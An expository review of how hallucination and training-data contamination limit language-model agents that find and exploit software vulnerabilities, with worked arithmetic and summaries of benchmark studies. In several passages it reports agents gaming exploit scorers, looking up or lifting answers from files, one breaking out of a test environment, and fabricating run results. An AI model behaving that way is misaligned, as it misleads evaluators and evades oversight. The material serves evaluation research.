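# Hallucination and data contamination as limits on automated exploit development by language models

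## What exploit development involves, and what hallucination and contamination mean

Exploit development is the work of writing a program or input, called an exploit, that uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to make the software do something its owner does not permit. Attackers write exploits, and so do defenders, because a working exploit shows maintainers that a flaw needs fixing soon. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, can now do a good part of this work, but there are two reasons to doubt how far they can be trusted. They sometimes hallucinate, which means they state as fact things that nothing in the code or the world supports. Their good results on hacking tests may also be due to contamination, which means the model had information about the answers.

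Most public knowledge of vulnerabilities comes through one catalogue, called CVE. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that it holds one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, and that partner organisations around the world publish the records. Under the catalogue's definition, which NIST's *Vulnerabilities* reproduces, a weakness in the code counts as a vulnerability only if someone who exploits it can harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

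A known vulnerability, also called an "N-day" or "one-day", is one that somebody has already published, often together with a patch. An unknown vulnerability, or "zero-day", is one that the software's maintainers have not yet heard of. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of a model it gave only to selected partners, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to known vulnerabilities, because many machines never receive the patch and the patch itself points to the flaw. The distinction also matters when testing a model, because anything published before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, may already be in its memory.

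A language model by itself only produces text. Most of the systems discussed here are agents, which are models that run tools in a loop, read the results and decide what to do next. Carlini and colleagues give the agent a copy of a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a suspicion, tests it by running the program, and repeats. At the end it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw. If it reports a flaw, it attaches a proof of concept (PoC), a minimal program or input meant to show that the flaw can be triggered.

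### Four stages of the work

Exploit development can be split into four stages: suspecting a flaw, triggering it, turning the trigger into a useful effect, and confirming the effect. A model can fail at any of them, and the failures look quite different at each stage.

Suspicion of a flaw comes from reading code or watching how a program responds. A model can misjudge where data travels, miss a check elsewhere in the program that makes the code safe, or blame a harmless feature that happens to accompany real flaws. All three errors appear in the categories of *Beyond True or False* (2026), which examines the reasoning in vulnerability reports that models write. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audits cases in which a model correctly labels code as vulnerable but gives a wrong explanation. The wrong explanation doesn't affect the score on a yes-or-no test, but it will probably hinder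 an agent that then has to trigger the flaw, because the agent has to work from that explanation.

Triggering means producing an input that sets off the flaw. The model's input may never reach the faulty code, or it may crash the program for an unrelated reason. To catch these failures, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) runs each submission against two versions of the software, one with the flaw and one with the fix. An input counts only if the two versions respond to it differently. The benchmark gives the agent a known flaw and its patch, so the agent skips the first stage, suspicion, and starts at triggering. This limits what the results can show about finding new flaws.

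Most of the difficulty is in the third stage. A crash is usually not the effect an attacker wants, and Lee and Brumley criticize earlier tests for counting one as a successful exploit. They instead describe a series of steps: reaching the code, triggering the flaw, gaining a limited ability inside the software's protective boundary, gaining a general ability outside it, and taking control. One flaw that Mythos Preview found is stuck at the early steps. It is a 16-year-old error in the video library FFmpeg that makes the program crash, and Carlini and colleagues thought anyone would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

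People also mistake exploitable flaws for unexploitable ones. The same group describes a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that someone reading the source code might have dismissed, because a standard defence normally blocks attacks on that kind of flaw. The defence did not cover the affected code, and the group learned this only because the model had tried to build the exploit.

Confirmation means checking whether the forbidden effect occurred. An execution check runs the candidate exploit and observes the result, so a model can't pass a good one just by claiming success. Lee and Brumley plant a fresh random value that the exploit must retrieve, so an agent that merely prints a plausible answer fails. How easy confirmation is depends on the flaw. For errors in how a program handles memory, Carlini and colleagues use a tool that flags illegal memory access, and they say it separates real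 bugs from hallucinations perfectly. That seems fair as a claim about whether a bug exists, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could exploit the bug. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, involve no illegal operation for a tool to catch, and the group concedes that it loses its near-perfect check for them.

### Four kinds of false output

"Hallucination" covers several things that need separating, because different checks catch them.

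The simplest kind of hallucination is a reference to a library, function or parameter that does not exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines code hallucination as a conflict with the facts, meaning the existing libraries and whatever the user supplied, so a plain syntax error does not count. Running the code exposes most such inventions immediately, but not all. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models programming requests that no correct program could satisfy, some theoretically impossible and some naming things that do not exist. Confident fabrication was the most common behaviour in every model, and about 21% of all the hallucinations were confident fabrications that ran without error but did not do what they claimed. Because the requests were chosen to be impossible, this figure does not indicate how often models fabricate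 in ordinary work, but it does show that running without error is weak evidence that a program is correct.

Agents add a second kind of hallucination, the invented run result. An agent may write that it ran the exploit and the target crashed when its log contains no such run. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for steps that an agent claims to have completed but never performed. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, has finer labels that also work well for security: a claimed action that is missing from the record, a state that never existed (such as a "created" file that is not there), and a claim of success that contradicts the evidence. It distinguishes these from forgetting, in which the agent loses track of something real. A reviewer can catch these hallucinations by comparing the agent's claims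 with the log, provided that the log is accurate.

In the third kind, the bug is real but the model wrongly calls it exploitable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. XBOW's blog post *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* lists "asserting impact without ever demonstrating it" among the forms that hallucination takes in the field. XBOW sells automated security testing, including validation, so it has an interest in saying this, but the description fits. It is harder to determine how often this happens. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This is encouraging, but a severity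 rating measures how bad a flaw would be, not whether an exploit works, and the reports had been filtered before the contractors saw them.

The last kind, false success, is an exploit that doesn't trigger the vulnerability, although the agent reports that it works or it passes an automatic check. This kind is the most troublesome for measuring ability, because it can pass the test meant to catch the other three. For example, a check that looks only for a crash will accept a crash from any cause.

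All four are errors about what is true, unlike gaming a scorer, where an agent gets credit through a gap in the marking. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman treat such gaming as one of two forms of cheating and judge it by its effect on the measurement. Their employer, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a clear case in its own logs from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular known vulnerability to cause a set effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models overwhelmed the server without using the vulnerability. CAISI found this in 4.8% of the logs from its internal version of the benchmark and calls the figure a lower bound.

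In that case the server really did go down, so the agent hallucinated nothing, but the score was still false. An honest mistake and a gamed test can both be scored as successes, and someone has to read the transcript to tell which occurred. Gaming calls for a better scorer, while a mistaken claim calls for a check that the agent cannot pass just by claiming success. The word "deliberate" needs care, because a transcript can show an agent working to pass the check instead of doing the task without settling whether it had anything like an intention to do so.

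### Five routes for contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the broadest recent scheme for classifying contamination. It defines a score as contaminated when information correlated with the answer reaches the system by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The scheme has five types. Four cover information that arrived during training, and they differ in what the information was about: the test item itself, the material behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general population of such items. The fifth covers information that arrived during the test.

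Direct contamination, the familiar kind, means that the test questions and answers are in the training data. In security, this happens when a public collection of vulnerable functions and their labels is included in a training set. A paraphrase or translation of the test data still counts. *Chasing Shadows*, a review by Evertz, Risse and colleagues of 72 security papers that rely on language models, measured the effect by deliberately leaking test data into a model's fine-tuning. Leaking 20% of it raised the model's F1 score (a combined measure of how many flaws it finds and how many of its findings are real) by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Outsiders usually can't prove a leak in a commercial model, so the review marks one as "likely" when the test was online before the model's cutoff.

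Keeping the test private does not prevent derivative contamination, in which a model has trained on the public information from which the test was built. Suppose an evaluator picks a CVE from 2024, writes a new task description, builds the vulnerable software, writes a new check and keeps all of it private. No training set can contain that test, but the evaluator knew the right answer only because a CVE record existed, along with a patch and perhaps a discussion among maintainers or a researcher's walkthrough. All of that was public, and the model may well have trained on it. Angulo and colleagues call the problem endemic in several fields, including cybersecurity, because experts must document the facts publicly before anyone can build a test on them.

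When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, the model in a few cases referred to walkthroughs that others had already published. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tries to limit such contamination by asking for a specific effect that differs from what a public exploit delivers. It also includes a condition without the reference proof of concept, but acknowledges that a model may still know the CVE.

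Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data includes an answer published after the question was written. Suppose an evaluator asks in January whether a newly reported crash can lead to full control of a machine, and in March a researcher publishes an exploit showing that it can. A model whose training data runs to June can answer from memory, even if the question itself never leaked and the answer wasn't public in January.

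The usual defence is to test only on events after the cutoff. This is a good defence, but later cutoffs leave less and less material to test on. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only months of usable material. Some developers state no cutoff, and one model's later training stage used data eight months newer than its first. Stated dates are also imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the official date and recommends using the release date as the safe bound. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), even that bound is less dependable for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. Security tests are left with few usable cases. Of the 40 CVEs in the kernel benchmark, only three postdate the documented cutoff of any model that its researchers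 could date. Cheng and colleagues built a test entirely from attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) that happened after their models' cutoffs, but it contains only 12 cases.

Even a newly discovered flaw may follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning. This is called distributional contamination. A benchmark might, for example, consist of new programs that all repeat one textbook mistake in textbook form. To detect this, Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators choose in advance a set of changes that preserve the problem, such as renamed parts or irrelevant additions, and report the score with and without them. Refactoring a well-known practice lab while keeping its flaw applies the same idea to exploitation. *Beyond True or False* did something similar with vulnerability reports. Rewriting code without changing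 what it does cut the models' reasoning score by 26.7% under a basic prompt, and by 14.5% when the prompt gave guidance on the type of weakness. Such a drop is evidence that the models rely on surface features, but not proof, because rewritten code can also be harder to read.

Acquired contamination happens during the test. CAISI found agents searching the web for write-ups of hacking-competition challenges and submitting the answers they found. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. In the most extreme form, an agent breaks out of the test environment, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, although published accounts disagree on whether the agents were looking for the answers or trying to understand the scorer. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent any of this. Angulo and colleagues distinguish acquisition, in which the agent changes what it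 knows about the answer, from gaming, in which it changes what the scorer does with an answer already fixed.

The scheme is more convincing as a list of contamination types than as a way to measure how well evaluations address them. Two outside coders applied it to published evaluations and often disagreed, especially over when the acquired type applies. Still, of the 38 documents that counted towards the results, none addressed all five types, and none fully reported on derivative contamination, which is the more important gap for tests built on CVEs.

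### Why the two obstacles are not alike

Hallucination limits what a model can do, in real attacks as well as in tests, because an agent may base its next steps on a function that does not exist or a crash that never happened. In November 2025, Anthropic named hallucination as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, based on an operation it had investigated.

Contamination in the first instance limits what people can learn from a score. A little arithmetic shows how much. Let *m* be the share of test tasks that a model can solve from memory, and *u* its success rate on the rest. If memory never fails, the score is

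*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*.

A model that scores 60% on a test has a 60% success rate on unfamiliar flaws if it remembered none of the tasks, but only 20% if it remembered half of them and solved all of those. Since nobody outside the developer usually knows *m*, the share of tasks remembered, a test of known flaws cannot by itself show how well a model will do on unknown ones. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days for this reason, arguing that a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody had found.

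The value of *m* is not always large, because a model can be exposed to an item without remembering it usefully. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples of Linux kernel code and found no measurable advantage from contamination. Of the samples counted as contaminated, about 84% carried no usable memory signal, and about 31% had the wrong category attached, so remembering them would have hurt. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* likewise found no significant difference in reasoning errors on CVEs from after the model's training date. By contrast, *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work in which models located the faulty file from a bug description alone in up to 76% of cases on a popular coding benchmark, against up to 53% on other software. None of these results concerns writing exploits. The two negative ones come from judging code, where the models had little skill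 for memory to inflate. A published exploit is more useful to remember than a "vulnerable" label, so the negative results may not carry over to exploit writing.

Contamination limits the model itself only when the model recalls a familiar flaw instead of examining the code. XBOW's post describes this pattern, in which a model infers a flaw because a server's response resembles past exploits. If the resemblance is misleading, the recalled flaw is a hallucination, so contamination and hallucination are the same mistake in this case.

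But the same memory can also be useful. Carlini and colleagues count "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons language models are good at this work, and they point out that most human experts also reuse known classes of vulnerability. A model that spots a new flaw because it resembles many old ones has done what a good human auditor does. Angulo and colleagues' account allows for this, since it treats prior access as contamination only relative to the ability the test is meant to measure. Remembering a published exploit is part of the skill when the test measures whether a model can attack unpatched machines using published flaws, but it makes the score nearly worthless as evidence that the model can find flaws nobody has seen.

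## How false claims accumulate, and when checking removes them

How much hallucination limits exploit development depends heavily on whether somebody tests the model's claims. Without testing, there are two good reasons to expect a model that hallucinates to do badly. The work takes many steps, and a false belief at any of them can ruin the rest. Real flaws are also rare, so even a fairly accurate model will raise mostly false alarms.

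### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that models make up false claims because both training and grading reward guessing over answering "I don't know".

The trouble starts in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare two jobs: producing valid statements, and sorting given statements into valid and invalid. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by counting as valid every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that for any model

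*error rate* ≥ 2 × *sorting error rate* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. This ratio is small for a fact such as a person's birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones in some area will also produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

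The error rate depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of them appear exactly once in that text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Some facts an exploit needs are similarly arbitrary and rarely mentioned, such as an odd default setting that appears in only one forum post.

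Whether code is vulnerable is a different kind of question, because the answer follows from the code. A mistake there looks more like another case in the paper, in which the model handles a problem badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right. Reasoning can fix that sort of mistake, and an agent can often look up a one-off fact by running a tool, so this half of the theory gives less reason for pessimism about agents than about chatbots.

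Tests used after pretraining can also encourage false claims. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way, including SWE-bench, where a software patch must pass a set of tests. A benchmark that gives a point only for a working exploit has the same problem, because an agent that honestly reports failure scores no better than one that submits a broken exploit.

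They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the first paper, tried this on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. As a precaution against hallucination, each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. The precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.61, although the model made fewer errors. When the question stated terms equivalent to losing one point per wrong answer, the precaution raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. Under stricter terms, equivalent to losing three or nine points,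 all four models scored below zero without the precaution. They would have scored higher by never answering, so telling a model the penalty for errors doesn't eliminate its overconfidence.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a transformer, the design underlying these models, always computes a next word and has no internal means of detecting that it lacks grounds for one. They also argue that incentives change only the style of the output, and that hallucination disappears only when an external system checks each claim against an established body of facts and blocks the ones that fail. Their claim that models cannot use uncertainty at all is hard to reconcile with the 2026 experiment, in which models withheld more answers as the stated threshold rose. Their external checker also needs a list of facts written beforehand, and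 no such list exists for unknown vulnerabilities. But their advice to use external checks suits exploit development well, because running an exploit is an external check that doesn't need a list.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some hallucination is unavoidable and grading makes it worse. That seems the most sensible reading, though nobody has established how much each factor contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. Bad incentives may also affect agents directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) links invented tool use to training on a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining.

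OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But an agent that abstains whenever it is unsure will find few vulnerabilities, since the search begins with uncertain guesses. Exploit development therefore depends on whether later checks remove the bad guesses.

### Errors in a chain of steps

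Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single error ruins the attempt, the chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the longest task an agent can complete with success rate *s* as about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. A small gain in accuracy therefore allows much longer tasks. At 95% accuracy an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps, and at 99% a task of about 69.

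The formula holds only if step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and treat the formula as a rough guide. The assumption about self-correction matters most for exploit development, because an agent can usually run something after each step and see what happened. If it notices every failure and retries once with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 97.5% of the time. The table shows what happens when the agent misses some failures or its retries succeed less often. All the numbers are illustrative.

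| After a failed step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retry | 60% |
| The agent notices every failure, and 95% of retries work | 97.5% |
| The agent notices half of the failures, and 95% of retries work | 77% |
| The agent notices every failure, and half of the retries work | 78% |
| The agent notices half of the failures, and half of the retries work | 68% |

Inventing the result of a run is damaging because an agent that wrongly records a step as done has no reason to retry it.

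There is good evidence that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the more new errors the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. This is encouraging for current agents, most of which reason, although adding numbers is much simpler than debugging an exploit.

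The chain formula describes results on longer and more realistic tasks fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), using 10,664 agent runs, found that a constant rate of decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success held up until a certain length and then dropped. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human. If the risk of failure is constant, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had found a bigger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% tasks were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

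Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The paper's better evidence comes from repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore probably fail it again.

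This counts against the 97.5% figure, though not decisively. Each of METR's runs restarts the whole task, while an agent retrying a single step can read the error message and try something else. How much the message helps depends on the mistake. A mistyped memory address is easy to fix, but if the agent is wrong about where the flaw is, all its retries will fail for the same reason.

### Rare flaws and the error rate of the check

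The base-rate argument applies to searching for flaws rather than building exploits. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 100 of them are flawed. A model flags 80% of the flawed places and 5% of the sound ones. That gives 80 true claims and 495 false ones, so its precision, the share of claims that are true, is about 14%.

These numbers are illustrative too, but they aren't outlandish. According to Xint, a security vendor, false positives can account for over 80% in traditional static-analysis tools, which scan code without running it. Now add an execution check that tests every claim:

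| Situation | True claims left | False claims left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| The check accepts 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| The check accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones | 72 | 198 | 27% |
| Only 10 places are flawed, no check | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Only 10 places are flawed, and the check accepts 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones | 7 | 5 | 59% |

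Before the check runs, there is about one true claim for every six false ones. A check multiplies this ratio by the rate at which it accepts true claims divided by the rate at which it accepts false ones. That factor is 90 for the good check and only 2.25 for the poor one. If the poor check accepted every true claim, its precision would rise only from 27% to 29%, because its low precision comes almost entirely from the false claims it accepts.

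The last two rows are the worrying ones for well-audited software. With a tenth as many flaws, the same model and the same good check produce a list that is about 40% false. A software developer's post, *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, similarly reports from experience that fabricated findings turn up most often when somebody asks a model for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. That is one person's impression, but we would expect it from both the arithmetic and the incentive theory.

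The calculation also assumes that the check's error rate is fixed, which is doubtful when an agent can keep trying. Suppose an agent can revise and resubmit each claim 50 times, and each resubmission of a false claim has an independent 1% chance of passing. About 39% of the false claims will eventually pass, making the good check nearly as bad as the poor one. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes the practical problem in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, slides from a security conference: "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" One defence is to keep the final check separate from whatever the agent practises on.

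Checking claims also does not recover flaws that the model never reports. In the example, the model misses 20 of the 100 flawed places, and the check wrongly rejects 8 more. A model may miss a flaw because it invented a reason why the code is safe, and the check cannot catch that error because there is no exploit to run.

### Success within k attempts

Developers of agents often report "pass@k", the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts reaches 40% within 10 attempts and 92% within 50.

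The 92% score is a fair measure of what the agent can achieve if a reliable check picks out the attempt that worked, since an attacker or a maintainer may need only one. Without a check, the user has 50 candidate exploits, two or three of which work on average, and picking one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time. With the good check from the table, about 83% of accepted candidates are real, and with the poor check about 11% are, but the 92% score is the same in all three cases.

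Again, the attempts may not be independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the agent always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case 50 attempts at a task achieve no more than one. METR's unanimous runs suggest that results often lean towards this pattern.

Success in all *k* attempts is a better measure of reliability. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the longest tasks agents could complete at least half the time were about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when they had to succeed in four runs out of four rather than in a single run. Benchmarks that report only the best of many attempts don't measure this consistency, which matters little for finding one bug offline but a lot for an agent that has to act on a live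 system without supervision.

### Where checks are cheap and where they are not

Checking takes the least effort for memory errors in a program that the agent can run on its own machine, because the agent can restart the program as often as needed and nobody has to interpret the result.

Even here, an execution check can pass a false claim. According to the post on fabricated conditions, models ignore a library's threat model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can control and what the calling program must do. For example, a function's documentation may tell the caller to check the length of the input first. A proof of concept that skips this step will crash, and a memory-checking tool will correctly flag the crash, but there is no vulnerability unless some real program makes the same mistake. The execution check does not test whether one does, so a person still has to read the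 claim.

Web applications are harder to check, though many of their flaws have effects that a program can observe. In an example from XBOW, an agent suspected that Z-Push, an open-source mail-synchronisation server, had an injection flaw, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The agent suspected this because the server's login behaviour resembled past cases. A separate program then compared the server's response times with those for known-safe inputs, and XBOW reported the flaw only once the delays proved consistent. Other checks look for an outbound connection from the server or for access to data that should be out of reach.

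These checks involve a trade-off, which Dolan-Gavitt illustrates with flaws that let an outsider read files on a server. A validator can require the agent to submit one request that returns a standard system file, but this lets through more false claims, presumably because the contents of such a file are easy to guess. It can instead require a script that returns any file the validator specifies. This check is harder to fool, but it rejects some real flaws, such as those that expose only certain files.

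When the target is remote, the checker usually can't see inside it or reset it, and network delays make timing tests less reliable. Demonstrating some effects, such as deleting data or stopping a service, also does harm. XBOW (2026) describes its own tests as "production-safe", a sensible restriction that will nonetheless leave some real flaws unconfirmed. Building a private copy of the target avoids these problems only if the copy has the same version and settings. In its review of failed runs, METR found that agents struggled most without clear feedback, so a remote target is probably harder for the agent as well as the checker.

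Business logic flaws are the hardest to check. If a shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice, whether that is a flaw depends on what the owner intended. XBOW says that most of its checks are deterministic but that it tests complex logic flaws against a generated threat model. If a language model writes that threat model, it could repeat the misunderstanding that produced the claim, and the check's errors would no longer be independent of the errors it is supposed to catch. XBOW advises buyers to ask whether validation relies on the same model that proposed the finding.

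In the earlier example, checking 575 claims confirms 72 flaws, or about eight checks for each confirmed flaw. If a check takes a minute of computer time, hallucination adds a few minutes per flaw and hardly limits the search. If a check takes half a day from somebody who knows how the software should behave, each confirmed flaw takes four working days, and the list will still contain any false claims that person misses. Hallucination therefore limits exploit development roughly in proportion to how long a check takes and how often it errs, and the same model can be very useful for memory errors but waste people's time on logic flaws.

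## Experiments that separate remembered vulnerabilities from new ones

Running an exploit can show that it works, but not whether the model devised it or remembered it. To tell these apart, researchers vary something that should matter mainly to a model relying on memory, such as the names in a program or the date of the flaws tested, and see whether the score falls. Most such changes also make the task harder or easier, so a lower score doesn't always mean that memory was helping.

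### Taking away the description

In an early experiment, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws in real software (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when the prompt included the CVE description and one (7%) when it did not. The other models they tried and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none.

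The experiment varied how much the agent was told about each flaw at the start, so it measured the gap between exploiting a flaw someone has already pointed out and finding one unaided. That gap was large, but the experiment provides much less evidence about memory. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so recall from training probably does not explain most of the successes. But the agent could search the web, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for these flaws were already public. A CVE description makes a good search query, so removing it hid any public exploit as well as the flaw.

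A third condition, with the description but without web access, would have shown how much of the 87% depended on looking things up. GPT-4 is now several generations old and the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies that change two things at once also can't separate their effects.

### Working back from a score

The formula from the first section, *s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*, gives a test score *s* in terms of *m*, the share of tasks a model solves from memory, and *u*, its success rate on the rest. Rearranging it gives

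*u* = (*s* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, including all 30 that it remembers. It solves only 10 of the 70 unfamiliar tasks, a success rate of about 14%.

This assumes that the agent solves every task it remembers. An agent might remember a published exploit but be unable to adapt it to the software version in the test. If it succeeds on a share *q* of the remembered tasks, the formula becomes *u* = (*s* − *mq*)/(1 − *m*). The table shows what a 40% score would imply in each case.

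| Share of tasks remembered | Success on the rest if memory always works | Success on the rest if memory works 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 33% | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 14% | 27% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% |

Reading *u* as the model's ability on the whole test also assumes that the remembered tasks are about as hard as the others, which may not be true. People write more about flaws that are easy or interesting to exploit, and a capable model might have solved many of those without having read about them. In that case *u* understates what the model can do. The formula also leaves out partial memory, because it treats each task as either remembered or unfamiliar. A half-remembered patch might raise the chance of success on a task from 20% to 40%.

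Researchers usually want to work backward from test scores to estimate *m*. If a model scores 40% on a test (*s*) and 25% on a version in which memory is useless (*u*), then *m* = (*s* − *u*)/(1 − *u*), or 20%. But if the changes that made memory useless would have lowered the model's score by 10 points even on software it had never seen, the right value for *u* is 35%, and *m* falls to about 8%. Few experiments measure this correction, which can easily be as large as the effect they are meant to detect.

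### Renaming the program

Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, tested five models on five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection of security teaching labs. They removed the guiding comments from each program, then made a second version that kept the same flaw but replaced every variable and function name with a meaningless numbered one.

No model produced a working exploit for any of the renamed programs, though GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt. The models might have failed because they were too weak for the exercises rather than because they relied on memory, so their results on the original programs are needed as a baseline. Some models succeeded on the originals in two of the five labs, and every model did worse after the renaming. The clearest case was Dolphin-Mistral, a small open model that did best on the originals and made many more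 mistakes on the renamed versions. Jin and colleagues suspect that it was trained on SEED Labs material.

Their other explanation is that models use names to understand code. A function called "check_password" is easier to follow than one called "function7", whether or not the reader has seen the program before. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it has no programs that the models had certainly never seen. Suppose renaming cut the success rate from 60% to 30% on the teaching labs, but only from 35% to 25% on newly written programs. About 10 points of the loss on the labs would then come from less readable code, and the other 20 might come from the models no longer recognizing the labs.

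Rewriting code lowered performance in *Beyond True or False*, but the loss nearly halved when the prompt gave guidance on the type of weakness. That guidance shouldn't restore a memory of the original program, so part of the loss probably came from difficulty in understanding the rewritten code.

The models also repeated certain mistakes. In one lab, every attempt miscalculated the same distance in memory. Two other labs involve a race between operations, so an attack normally needs many tries, but 60% of the attempts at each made only one. In one of these labs, 60% of attempts also added locks, which are good practice in ordinary code but prevent the race that the attack needs. Jin and colleagues speculate that the models had learned what an attack looks like without learning why it works. If they are right, familiarity with a type of attack isn't enough to produce a working exploit, and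 can even lead a model to write the wrong code.

The study is small, with 25 model-lab pairs. It scored exploits by comparing them with hand-made solutions and counting the errors that would stop them working. Its models are old, and Jin and colleagues note that the first reasoning models appeared too late for them to test. The models' complete failure on renamed labs is weak evidence about current systems, some of which write exploits for real operating systems. Comparing original and renamed programs is still a useful design, especially with the missing control added.

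### Leaking the answers on purpose

Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked test data into training, the reverse of renaming, which is meant to keep a model from relying on memory. This let them control the share that was leaked. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on 60% of each of three public collections of functions labelled as vulnerable or safe. They then trained further copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions added to the training data. As the first section reported, the F1 score rose almost in proportion to the leak.

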